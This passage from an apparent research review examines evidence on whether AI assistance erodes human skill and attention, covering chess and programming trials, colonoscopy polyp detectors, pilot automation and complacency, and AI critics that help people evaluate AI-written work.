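*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), a physics experiment with 121 students, suggests that stronger students are more at risk. It measured self-regulated learning, roughly how far students plan and monitor their own studying. Among the top third of students, hints recommended by a generative AI system lowered self-regulation by about half a standard deviation, and recommended workbook answers with explanations lowered it by almost a full standard deviation, though the difference between the two was not significant. Neither had a significant effect on the middle or bottom third. Perhaps strong students had more self-regulation to lose, but with only about 40 students in each third, the pattern could easily be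 due to chance. Self-regulation is also only an indirect measure of skill, since a student may monitor her work less and still solve the problems.

### Two studies of chess players

Chess suits research on unaided skill because a program can judge the quality of every move and people ordinarily play without help. The twelve-week trial by Poulidis and the Bastanis is the strongest test in this area of taking feedback away, but its meaning depends on exactly what each group received, which *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a web page about the project, describes.

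All the students played against a chess engine adjusted to their level. When a position contained an important opportunity, the program alerted the student that there was an optimal move, without revealing it. After she moved, the program either confirmed that she had found the best move or showed her the one she had missed and explained why it mattered. One of the two groups could also press a button before moving to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

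The students were motivated by most standards. All 216 belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*), and they could earn up to $150 in bonuses. Even so, having a button to request AI help cut their improvement from 64% to 30%. INSEAD Knowledge adds that students with the button played better during training, although the others eventually caught up. Students with the button went from about five requests per game in the first week to eleven in the last. In tests without AI, they did substantially worse than the others, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained when the researchers retested them weeks later.

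Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter predicted this crossover, and the trial that found it had about seven times as many people as the average experiment on feedback frequency. But the result does not confirm their hypothesis, because the harm came from giving people the answers. The group that received only alerts and corrections learned the most.

Part of the harm may have come from playing less. Students with the button played 24% fewer training games, and many reported that using it made their successes feel less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, that drop would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%. The actual gain was 30%, so lost practice is probably not the whole explanation. More motivated students lost less than others, but more skilled students did not. When researchers asked students with the button what training they would choose in future, 40%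 chose training with no tips, the most common answer.

The 64% gain is encouraging for automated feedback, because human opponents don't announce that a position is critical, so students who had only learned to wait for alerts should have struggled in the tests. Glessmer reports that both groups improved more than club members who did not take part. But those members had neither the practice games nor the alerts and corrections, so it is hard to say how much the feedback contributed.

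After revising their analysis in the other chess study, now titled *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert no longer find that feedback on either successes or failures has a causal effect. The earlier analysis looked like evidence that feedback alone can do harm, at least when it follows a success.

Riedl and Bogert's data come from Lichess, a free online platform where players can have a program grade every move of a finished game. They followed each player for up to 50 games against chess bots. Because the analysis comes after the game, the next game tests unaided skill. In the uncorrected data, each analysis of a lost game was associated with a rise of 0.05 points in later move accuracy, and each analysis of a won game with an equal fall. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and averaged 88, so ten analysed losses would be associated with a gain of only half a point.

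But players choose which games to analyse, and they asked for feedback on 21% of wins but only 11% of losses. Someone who studies a loss is probably keen to improve, and might improve just as much without the program. To separate the effect of feedback from that of keenness, Riedl and Bogert used two factors that affect whether people analyse games but should not directly improve their play. One was whether a player had already discovered the feature. The other was how many games other people analysed that day, which would fall if the feature was unavailable. With this correction, the estimated effect of feedback was zero for wins, for losses and overall.

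The correction is open to question. Riedl and Bogert count a player as having discovered the feature once she has used it, and keen players may try it sooner. They adjust for experience and time on the platform, but this may not fully remove the problem. Still, the case for harm was already weak because the original effects were so small, and it is weaker now that the researchers themselves attribute the pattern to motivation.

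The result of zero also suggests that, on average, players learned nothing from the feedback that they would not have learned anyway, even though the Lichess program showed them the best move in every position. Riedl and Bogert suspect that many people enjoy replaying their wins and don't work out why they lost, but they could not measure how carefully players studied the analysis. In the trial by Poulidis and the Bastanis, the program picked out the important positions, and students without the button had to commit to a move before they saw the answer. These differences may explain why automated feedback looks more useful in that trial, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

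Feedback did seem to narrow the Lichess players' choice of openings. Those who had used the analysis more were more likely to repeat the same openings, and the variety of openings across the platform fell after updates to the analysis feature. Code reviewers who learn from the same AI critic could also start looking for the same bugs and missing the same ones, although chess openings are weak evidence for that.

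The problem of motivation applies more directly to code reviewers. The reviewers who care most about finding bugs might both read the critic's comments most and review best without the critic. A company that found this correlation could not conclude that the comments had taught the reviewers anything.

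## Do people learn less when AI gives them answers?

Chess students who could ask for the best move improved about half as much as those who could not. But a chess program offers little besides moves, while a chatbot can also explain or give hints. Results have ranged from clear losses to large gains in trials of generative AI that end with a test taken without it. Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations across 22 estimates from 13 such trials. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of programming courses and found no reliable effect (0.14, with a margin of error from −0.18 to 0.47), though some of those studies let students keep the AI during the test.

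The best-known learning loss comes from the mathematics experiment that Cash and colleagues describe. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues ran it in Turkish high schools. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, reports that a version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The evidence that hints do less harm than answers is stronger here than in the comparisons below, because the researchers decided who got which version instead of letting people choose.

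### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin studied programmers, whose work is closer to code review. They asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to write two short programs with it. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

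According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison, but they plausibly explain it by the practice people got fixing errors. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors while writing the programs, and the median programmer with AI ran into one. The errors made without AI were also more often about Trio itself, and fixing them required the concepts that the quiz tested. If the explanation is right, programmers learn to find bugs partly by getting stuck on them, and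 an AI critic that points out the bugs first would take away that practice.

The trial has several weaknesses. Participants took the quiz minutes after programming, so we don't know whether the gap would have lasted a week. They knew about the quiz, but they were paid a flat $150 and told to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to stop and learn. Some people in the AI group later wrote that they wished they had paid more attention to the library, and one admitted to getting "lazy". Shen and Tamkin did take unusual care to prevent cheating. In their first pilot, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, so they switched to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

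### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also used the recordings to sort the AI group by how people worked with the assistant.

| What people did | Number of people | Quiz score | Time on the tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
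| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking the AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The bottom row, which Shen and Tamkin call "iterative AI debugging", seems to count against AI critics. These four people used the assistant to find faults and confirm that code was right, and they scored lower than people who had it write everything. Shen and Tamkin's examples of their messages include pasted error reports and a request to confirm that some code looked right so that the person could move on to the next function. They say that the four relied on the assistant to solve problems rather than to clarify their own understanding.

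But this group had only four people, and the label may not describe most of what they did. Each sent between five and fifteen messages, so together they sent at least twenty. Shen and Tamkin counted only nine debugging messages in the entire AI group, so more than half of these four people's messages must have been of another kind. The four also took longest over the tasks, perhaps because they found the material hard. People who find material hard tend both to ask for more help and to do badly on quizzes. This could also explain why people across the AI group with a larger share of debugging messages scored lower (r = −0.41). These results are a good reason to run an experiment on people who rely on a critic, but they are weak evidence about what it would find.

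### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited far more people, 1,222 across three experiments. In the first, which took about 13 minutes, participants worked through twelve fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the other group.

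That gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed about 3% of the AI group and 26% of the other group, which therefore lost many of its weakest members. In the second experiment, they screened people with three easy problems before the AI appeared, and the two groups lost similar shares. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but remained statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, it was 76% against 89%.

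Participants could also skip problems. The AI group skipped more often in all three experiments, although the difference in the second could have been due to chance. In each experiment, the difference in skipping was about half the size of the difference in correct answers, so part of the apparent loss of ability may be unwillingness to try. Participants earned nothing for a correct answer and had just lost a tool that did the work for them, and they are unlikely to have forgotten how to divide fractions in ten minutes. Unwillingness could still matter for oversight, because a code reviewer who is used to having an AI critic's list of problems may be less inclined to read the code closely when the list is empty. But Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the effect may not last until the next day.

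The second experiment also compared people who wanted answers with people who wanted hints:

| How people said they used the AI | Share of the AI group | Later problems solved without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly for answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| (Group that had no AI) | – | 77% |

People who asked for hints may have been better at fractions, or more determined, than people who asked for answers, which could explain why answers appeared to do a lot of harm and hints none. People who had the AI but ignored it did much better than people who never had it, although both groups had practised unaided. The AI can hardly have caused that difference. More likely, the people who ignored it were already better at fractions or more determined, and three easy screening problems were not enough to reveal this.

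Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, and its cause is equally uncertain. Participants finished a game with the help of an AI assistant that had access to the best move, then played two similar endgames alone. People who often asked for the best move did better while they had help and worse afterwards, while people who often explained their own thinking to the assistant did better afterwards. On average, though, the 111 people who had used AI did about as well in the two solo endgames as 100 people who had played without it throughout.

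Li and colleagues then reworded real messages from these conversations and sent them to the assistant again. The assistant was more likely to name the next move when a message asked for it directly, and more likely to describe the position when a message asked whether the last move had been a mistake. So the way a person asks changes the kind of help she gets, though nobody has yet shown that it changes what she learns.

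### Trials that found no loss

In one programming trial that Contractor and Reyes include in their comparison, students worked with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor called Iris, or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but learned about as much.

Contractor and Reyes's own trial found a learning gain from AI. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. On a test immediately afterwards, students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than those without it, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their essays were hardly better than the other students' while they had AI, but the essays they wrote without it a week later were clearer and more relevant to the question. Students with AI had spent less of their time writing and more reading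 and searching.

Some of the first gain may be due to cheating. Students with AI were about 13 percentage points more likely to break the rules during that test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for a third of their lead. They recorded rule-breaking only for the first test, so it does not obviously explain the lead a week later. Here too, the result depended on how people used the AI. Students who had it do the work wrote much better essays at the time, but that advantage was gone a week later. Students who had it explain things kept most of their gain on the test. However, the estimates for these smaller groups are imprecise, and the students chose how to use the AI.

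*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) also found a gain. In this trial, 334 university students prepared for an economics test from a textbook, and those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher. Students who had the tutor from the start did slightly better than those who had to read alone for ten minutes first, contrary to what the researchers expected. Fischer and colleagues found larger gains for students who started out knowing less, whereas Contractor and Reyes found hardly any gain for the academically weakest quarter.

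Lira and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with Shen and Tamkin's, because their AI produced the finished product, rewriting a cover letter in one click. In their main experiment, with 2,238 people, those who practised with the AI typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone. When both groups then wrote without it, those who had practised with the AI wrote better letters, by 0.38 standard deviations that day and 0.41 the next. In a later experiment, people who only looked at an AI-written letter, without practising, improved just as much.

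GPT-4o graded these letters, which may have favoured people who had just seen an AI's style. Human judges also preferred the letters of people who had practised with AI, but by a smaller margin. They picked these letters as more likely to win an interview in 54% of comparisons, against 50% for letters by people who had practised alone. When Lira and colleagues compared the tool with feedback from professional editors, GPT-4o gave higher grades to people who had practised with the tool, but human judges saw no difference.

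### What could explain the difference

One explanation is that the AI in Lira's experiment replaced practice that taught people little. A day later, people who had practised alone wrote no better than people who had not practised. Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned more from working alone, because they had to resolve errors themselves, which taught them about the library. Trattner makes the general point that people can learn more from using a tool than from no practice and still learn less than from active practice, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing what the comparison group did.

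How much people learn from an answer also depends on how much it shows about how to produce it. A good cover letter has short sentences and clear formatting, which a reader can easily see and copy. Lira and colleagues themselves doubt that the solution to a mathematics or programming problem teaches as much, since it does not reveal the procedure behind it. For example, someone who has forgotten about common denominators will not learn about them from seeing that 5/6 − 1/3 = 1/2.

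The third difference is whether people had time and a reason to learn. The studies by Contractor and Reyes, Fischer, and Lira all rewarded people for doing well on the unaided test. Fischer's students also could not finish early, so using the tutor saved them no time. Shen and Tamkin told people to hurry, and Liu and colleagues paid people the same whatever they scored. Contractor and Reyes warn that students outside the laboratory often use AI to finish sooner, and that their own result may not hold in that case. They point to an observational study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework marks rose and their exam marks fell. The drop in exam marks was concentrated among those who finished their homework unusually fast.

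Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, since the chess students could earn bonuses and still overused the button. None of these trials varied the reward while keeping the task the same, so it is hard to say how much incentives matter. Still, a code reviewer with a long queue is more like Shen and Tamkin's programmers than like students who have half an hour to prepare for a paid test.

### Is a critique an answer?

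It depends on the person's task. A comment that names a flaw is the answer for someone who has to find the flaw, but someone who has to decide whether to approve the work must still judge whether the comment is correct, whether the flaw is serious and whether there are others.

Working alone, a reviewer of the "/safedir" function would have to notice the faulty check, think of a folder that would get through, and decide whether that matters. CriticGPT did the first two steps in its comment. Shen and Tamkin's programmers practised similar steps when they ran into errors without AI, so their trial is a reason to expect that critics will weaken people's ability to find and diagnose flaws. It is much weaker evidence about the ability to judge a flaw that someone else has pointed out.

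The reviewer gets practice at judging only if she judges the comment herself. Learners in several of these trials had little reason to question the AI. Liu's assistant had the correct solution in advance, and Li's had the best move. An AI critic raises false alarms, which give a reviewer a reason to check its comments and some practice in doing so. The bugs it misses give her no such practice, because nothing draws her attention to them. After a year she might be good at dismissing bad comments but poor at noticing problems that no comment mentions, though none of these trials tested this.

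A reviewer also has less choice than a chatbot user. People in Liu's and Li's experiments could ask for a hint or an explanation instead of the answer. If a critic posts its findings before the reviewer opens the code, she gets the answer even if she would have asked for another kind of help.

Lira's result gives some reason for optimism, because a critique usually includes an explanation. A finished program does not show how its author avoided a security hole, but a reviewer who reads a comment saying that the check confuses similarly named folders learns something she can use again. Such comments should help most with flaws she could not have found herself.

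Trattner describes the closest evidence on learning to judge, a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people checked claims in conversation with an AI. They were more accurate with its help. But their accuracy before receiving help in each session did not detectably improve over the four weeks, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the AI caused the decline.

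## Skill and attention in trained professionals who work with automation

Most people in the chatbot trials were learning something new, so the trials provide little evidence about deskilling. Doctors and pilots provide better evidence, because many were good at their jobs before a machine began to help. But a doctor may miss a growth in the bowel because she wasn't looking closely, rather than because she has lost skill.

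### Doctors who use polyp detectors

During a colonoscopy, the doctor draws a camera back through the bowel and looks for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if left in place. Researchers usually judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor missed, so a fall in her rate could mean that she searched less well or that fewer of her patients had adenomas.

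Polyp detectors and AI critics both point out things a person may have missed, but a polyp detector leaves more of the work to its user. It can mark only what is on the screen, so the doctor still has to steer the camera and expose the folds of the bowel, whereas an AI critic for code can read the whole change. AI critics might therefore cause some deskilling even if polyp detectors cause none.

Three studies bear most directly on how AI detectors affect doctors' unaided work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined the records of four Polish clinics that introduced a detector in late 2021. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori et al., 2026) followed doctors in Norway before they had a detector, while they used one, and after they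 gave it up. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared three doctors with a detector and three without, all of whom had just finished training.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Orzeszko and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 6 newly trained |
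| Unaided colonoscopies | 1,443 | 3,274 (of 5,013 in all) | 6,000 |
| Comparison | Before AI, and on AI-free days once it was in use | Before AI, and after its removal | Doctors trained with AI, and doctors trained without it |
| What counts as a success | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
| Unaided detection | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Inexperienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after | 35.5% if trained with AI, 30.3% if not |

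The studies seem to show a loss, no change and a gain. None of them assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI, and each result has other possible explanations.

### What else changed in the Polish clinics

The Polish doctors were highly experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics were taking part in a trial in which the detector came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare the three months before the detector was introduced with the AI-free days in the three months after. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop as large as the one they found, and the margin of error ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

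But the clinics' caseload also changed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. That is possible, but the study counted diagnostic colonoscopies, and some of the extra ones presumably replaced screening appointments, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than those counts did. Budzyń and colleagues did not have records of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to settle this.

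The two groups of patients also differed. The second group included more men, who have adenomas more often, but it was younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. After adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the second group. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so the adjustment may have missed other differences.

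Even with the detector on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before it arrived, although that gap could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling had lowered the doctors' unaided performance, and that this effect may exaggerate the benefits of AI in randomised trials. But if the patients seen after the detector arrived had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without AI.

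The clinics with the highest starting rates also had the largest drops. One fell 12 points from 39.7%, while another fell less than one point from 21.7%. Doctors at the best clinics may have had more skill to lose. Those clinics may also have had an unusually good three months by luck and then returned to their normal level, which Budzyń and colleagues accept could explain the largest drops.

### After the detector is gone

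The Norwegian study avoids some of these problems, because each doctor went through all three phases and the researchers planned the comparison in advance. With the detector, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies, up from 31.9%. Pedersen and colleagues had expected that gain to last, but once they adjusted for differences between doctors, unaided detection was almost the same after AI as before it.

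For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a true fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the detector than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have been unenthusiastic about the tool. People who hardly rely on a tool have little chance to lose skill by using it, so this was a fairly weak test of deskilling. It was weaker still because it counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, and detectors mostly help with smaller ones.

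The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their colonoscopies in the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and they may have improved in that time for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the result depends mainly on the other four.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing could reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish drop might therefore fade once the detector is gone. Greengrass's suggestion that clinicians keep working as if prompts were still coming would fit this explanation. So would an experiment by Troya and colleagues, cited by both groups, in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance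 across the screen when a detector was on. Doctors who get used to searching less with the detector may also search less on days without it. Nobody has checked this by tracking doctors' eyes on those days.

Even a temporary effect could matter to a company that uses an AI critic every day. If the critic breaks down, the reviewers will have to work without AI help, like the Polish doctors, before they have had time to recover their old habits.

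### Learning with a detector

Orzeszko and colleagues' result suggests that training with a detector can improve how well doctors perform without one. All six doctors had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies in training, and the researchers then examined the first 1,000 that each performed without AI. Those who had trained with a detector found more adenomas, and they found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss, in 12.5% of patients, against 7.1% for the others.

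The comparison is less precise than its 6,000 patients make it look, because it is between two groups of only three doctors. In the Norwegian study, the seven inexperienced doctors' detection rates before they used AI ranged from 22% to 46%, partly because they saw different patients. If newly trained doctors in Poland vary nearly as much, two groups of three could easily differ by five points regardless of their training.

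The doctors who trained with AI also spent longer on the inspection, about nine minutes rather than eight, though inspection times were missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues think these doctors learned to look more carefully because they saw frequent alerts during training. If so, the doctors gained a useful habit from the detector but may not have become any better at recognising polyps. Reviewers might benefit from AI critics in the same way, by learning to read harmless-looking code more slowly after often seeing a critic find bugs in it.

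There is little other evidence on trainees. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026), a meta-analysis of randomised trials, confirms that trainees find more adenomas while the detector is on, but none of its trials tested them afterwards without it.

### How strong is the evidence for deskilling?

A fourth colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues in Japan, lasted three years and found no decline in unaided detection. According to Pedersen and colleagues, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, and the others stayed the same. But throughout the study, the doctors used AI for some patients and not for others. The researchers acknowledge in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that this makes it difficult to separate the direct effect of AI from any skill the doctors gained by using it.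 The doctors may also have improved with time alone.

These studies do not establish that polyp detectors make experienced doctors lose skill. Only one study found a drop, which has several rival explanations, and the better-designed study found no significant change. The studies also do not rule out a moderate loss, or one that takes many years to appear. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions, in a published reply to letters about it (printed beside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Mori also worked on the Norwegian study.

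Summaries of this research can be out of date. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched the medical literature in July and August 2026 and names only the Polish study as direct evidence on deskilling, although the Norwegian study had appeared in June. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) covers both and calls the findings inconsistent.

Van de Sande and colleagues would call even a real drop "skill reallocation". They think doctors may practise one part of the job less because a machine does it reliably, and put the effort into other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the machine is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure whether doctors had improved at anything else. The possibility of reallocation is only limited reassurance for an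 overseer, because noticing what the machine missed is one of the abilities she needs to keep.

### Pilots

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori compare their result to *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), a study in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and so rarely get to land a plane, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The study is good evidence that manual skill fades without practice, but it does not isolate the effect of automation, since both groups fly highly automated aircraft.

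Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested the handling and thinking skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane reasonably well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

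Those mental tasks are closer to an overseer's job than steering is. A code reviewer also has to keep track of what a program is doing and notice when something does not fit. But the study was small, and Casner and colleagues had no record of how well the same pilots had done these tasks before they flew automated planes, so some may never have been good at them.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the mental tasks. Perhaps following what the automation is doing gives pilots mental practice, or perhaps less capable pilots are more easily distracted. If the first explanation is right, inattention can itself lead to deskilling, and a reviewer who works through the code as well as reading the AI critic's comments may keep skills that she would lose by only reading the comments.

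### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains automation complacency by how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks cannot watch all of them closely. If one task is monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, checking it rarely turns up anything, while the other tasks visibly suffer when she neglects them. Her attention therefore shifts to those tasks, and she has no reason to shift it back until something goes wrong. When the machine does fail, she may not look at the relevant information, or may look at it without taking it in.

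*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known demonstration. Volunteers in a flight simulation kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system watched the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The volunteers had to step in whenever the system missed one. The system caught the same share of faults throughout for some volunteers, while for others it switched every ten minutes between catching most faults and catching only about half.

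People whose system kept changing noticed 82% of the faults it missed, compared with only 33% for people whose system was consistent. When watching the gauges was their only job, people noticed nearly all the missed faults with either kind of system. This is the strongest evidence for the attentional account, because people could detect the faults and failed to do so only when they had other work. It also suggests that a reviewer might do well in a quiet trial of an AI critic and badly on a busy day.

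Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a similar experiment that included a group with no automated help. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft, followed its position on a map and responded to 100 events. Half had an aid that signaled events and gave instructions for responding to them. The aid failed to signal six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to signal, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenter had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

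The students thought the aid was right about 81% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. They still relied on it when they should not have, so too much trust does not seem to be the explanation. Reminding reviewers that an AI critic makes mistakes may therefore not change much.

Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for students without it, because the aid helped them on the many events it handled correctly. A company that looked only at the total could miss the new errors. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious those errors are.

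### Wrong advice and missing advice

People may react differently to an AI critic's false alarms and to its misses. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared two kinds of automation failure in a simulated industrial control task. An aid helped participants diagnose faults and worked perfectly for several trials. When it first failed, it gave one group wrong advice and the other group no advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than no advice, which made people slower but only modestly less accurate.

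The result may not mean that a critic's false alarms are more dangerous than the bugs it misses. Participants in that experiment had a fault to explain, so they could hardly overlook missing advice. When a critic reports nothing, a reviewer cannot tell whether it missed a bug or the code is good, so nothing prompts her to look for bugs herself.

Research on breast screening supports that worry. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British specialists examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the specialists' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without AI. The size of the effect in a real clinic is uncertain because the experiment had only ten readers and deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

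Wrong advice misleads specialists too. Sánchez also reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, respectively. Experience evidently helped, but even very experienced radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Because the radiologists always saw a suggestion, part of each gap may come from good suggestions helping them rather than bad ones misleading them.

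Wrong advice may be as harmful from a person as from a machine. Sánchez mentions a further experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A wrong comment from a respected colleague could also mislead a code reviewer, but a colleague does not comment on every change.

The type of help probably matters. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) argues that the more automation helps when it is correct, the more it hurts when it fails. By that reasoning, a critic that explains a bug and writes the fix should help more when it is right, and do more harm when it is wrong, than one that highlights a line. Jain and colleagues' raters fit this pattern, since they tended to follow an assistant's mistakes when it added a verdict to its evidence.

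### Can training prevent it?

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts too and that simple practice does not overcome it. This is plausible if complacency is a problem of attention, because people who practice more with a reliable machine mostly get more experience of finding nothing wrong.

Training aimed at automation bias has had mixed results. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues taught some participants about the bias. Those participants followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid than people without the training, but missed just as many events that the aid had failed to flag. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error.

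A newer trial, which Sánchez also describes, involved 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of the doctors, the model's suggestions contained serious deliberate errors in three of the cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The course did not make them immune to the errors, but because every doctor had taken it, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

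## What happens when AI helps people judge AI output

The doctors and pilots in those studies used machines to help them examine patients and fly planes. People who oversee AI instead judge work that an AI has produced. A smaller group of experiments gave people AI help with that job. These experiments show fairly well how the help changes people's judgments while they have it, but they show much less about people's skill without it.

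### Critics help people find more flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, describe an early experiment at OpenAI. They trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries of stories and articles, then asked paid labellers to list as many flaws as they could. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw up to eight comments from the model, with the ones it rated most helpful at the top, and could click one to copy it into their list.

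Labellers who saw the model's comments listed about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. They might have been accepting bad comments from the model, so the researchers included summaries in which a writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. The writer then checked whether each labeller had found it and whether the labeller's comments were valid. Labellers found 27% of the hidden flaws alone and 45% with the model's help. The share of valid comments hardly changed (73% alone, 71% with the model), so the longer lists were about as reliable as the shorter ones.

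The comments also made people harsher. Unaided labellers found something wrong with 54% of the model-written summaries and rated the full set 5.6 out of 7 on average. Labellers who saw the comments found something wrong with 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. If developers use ratings like these to train a chatbot, a critic could change what the chatbot learns.

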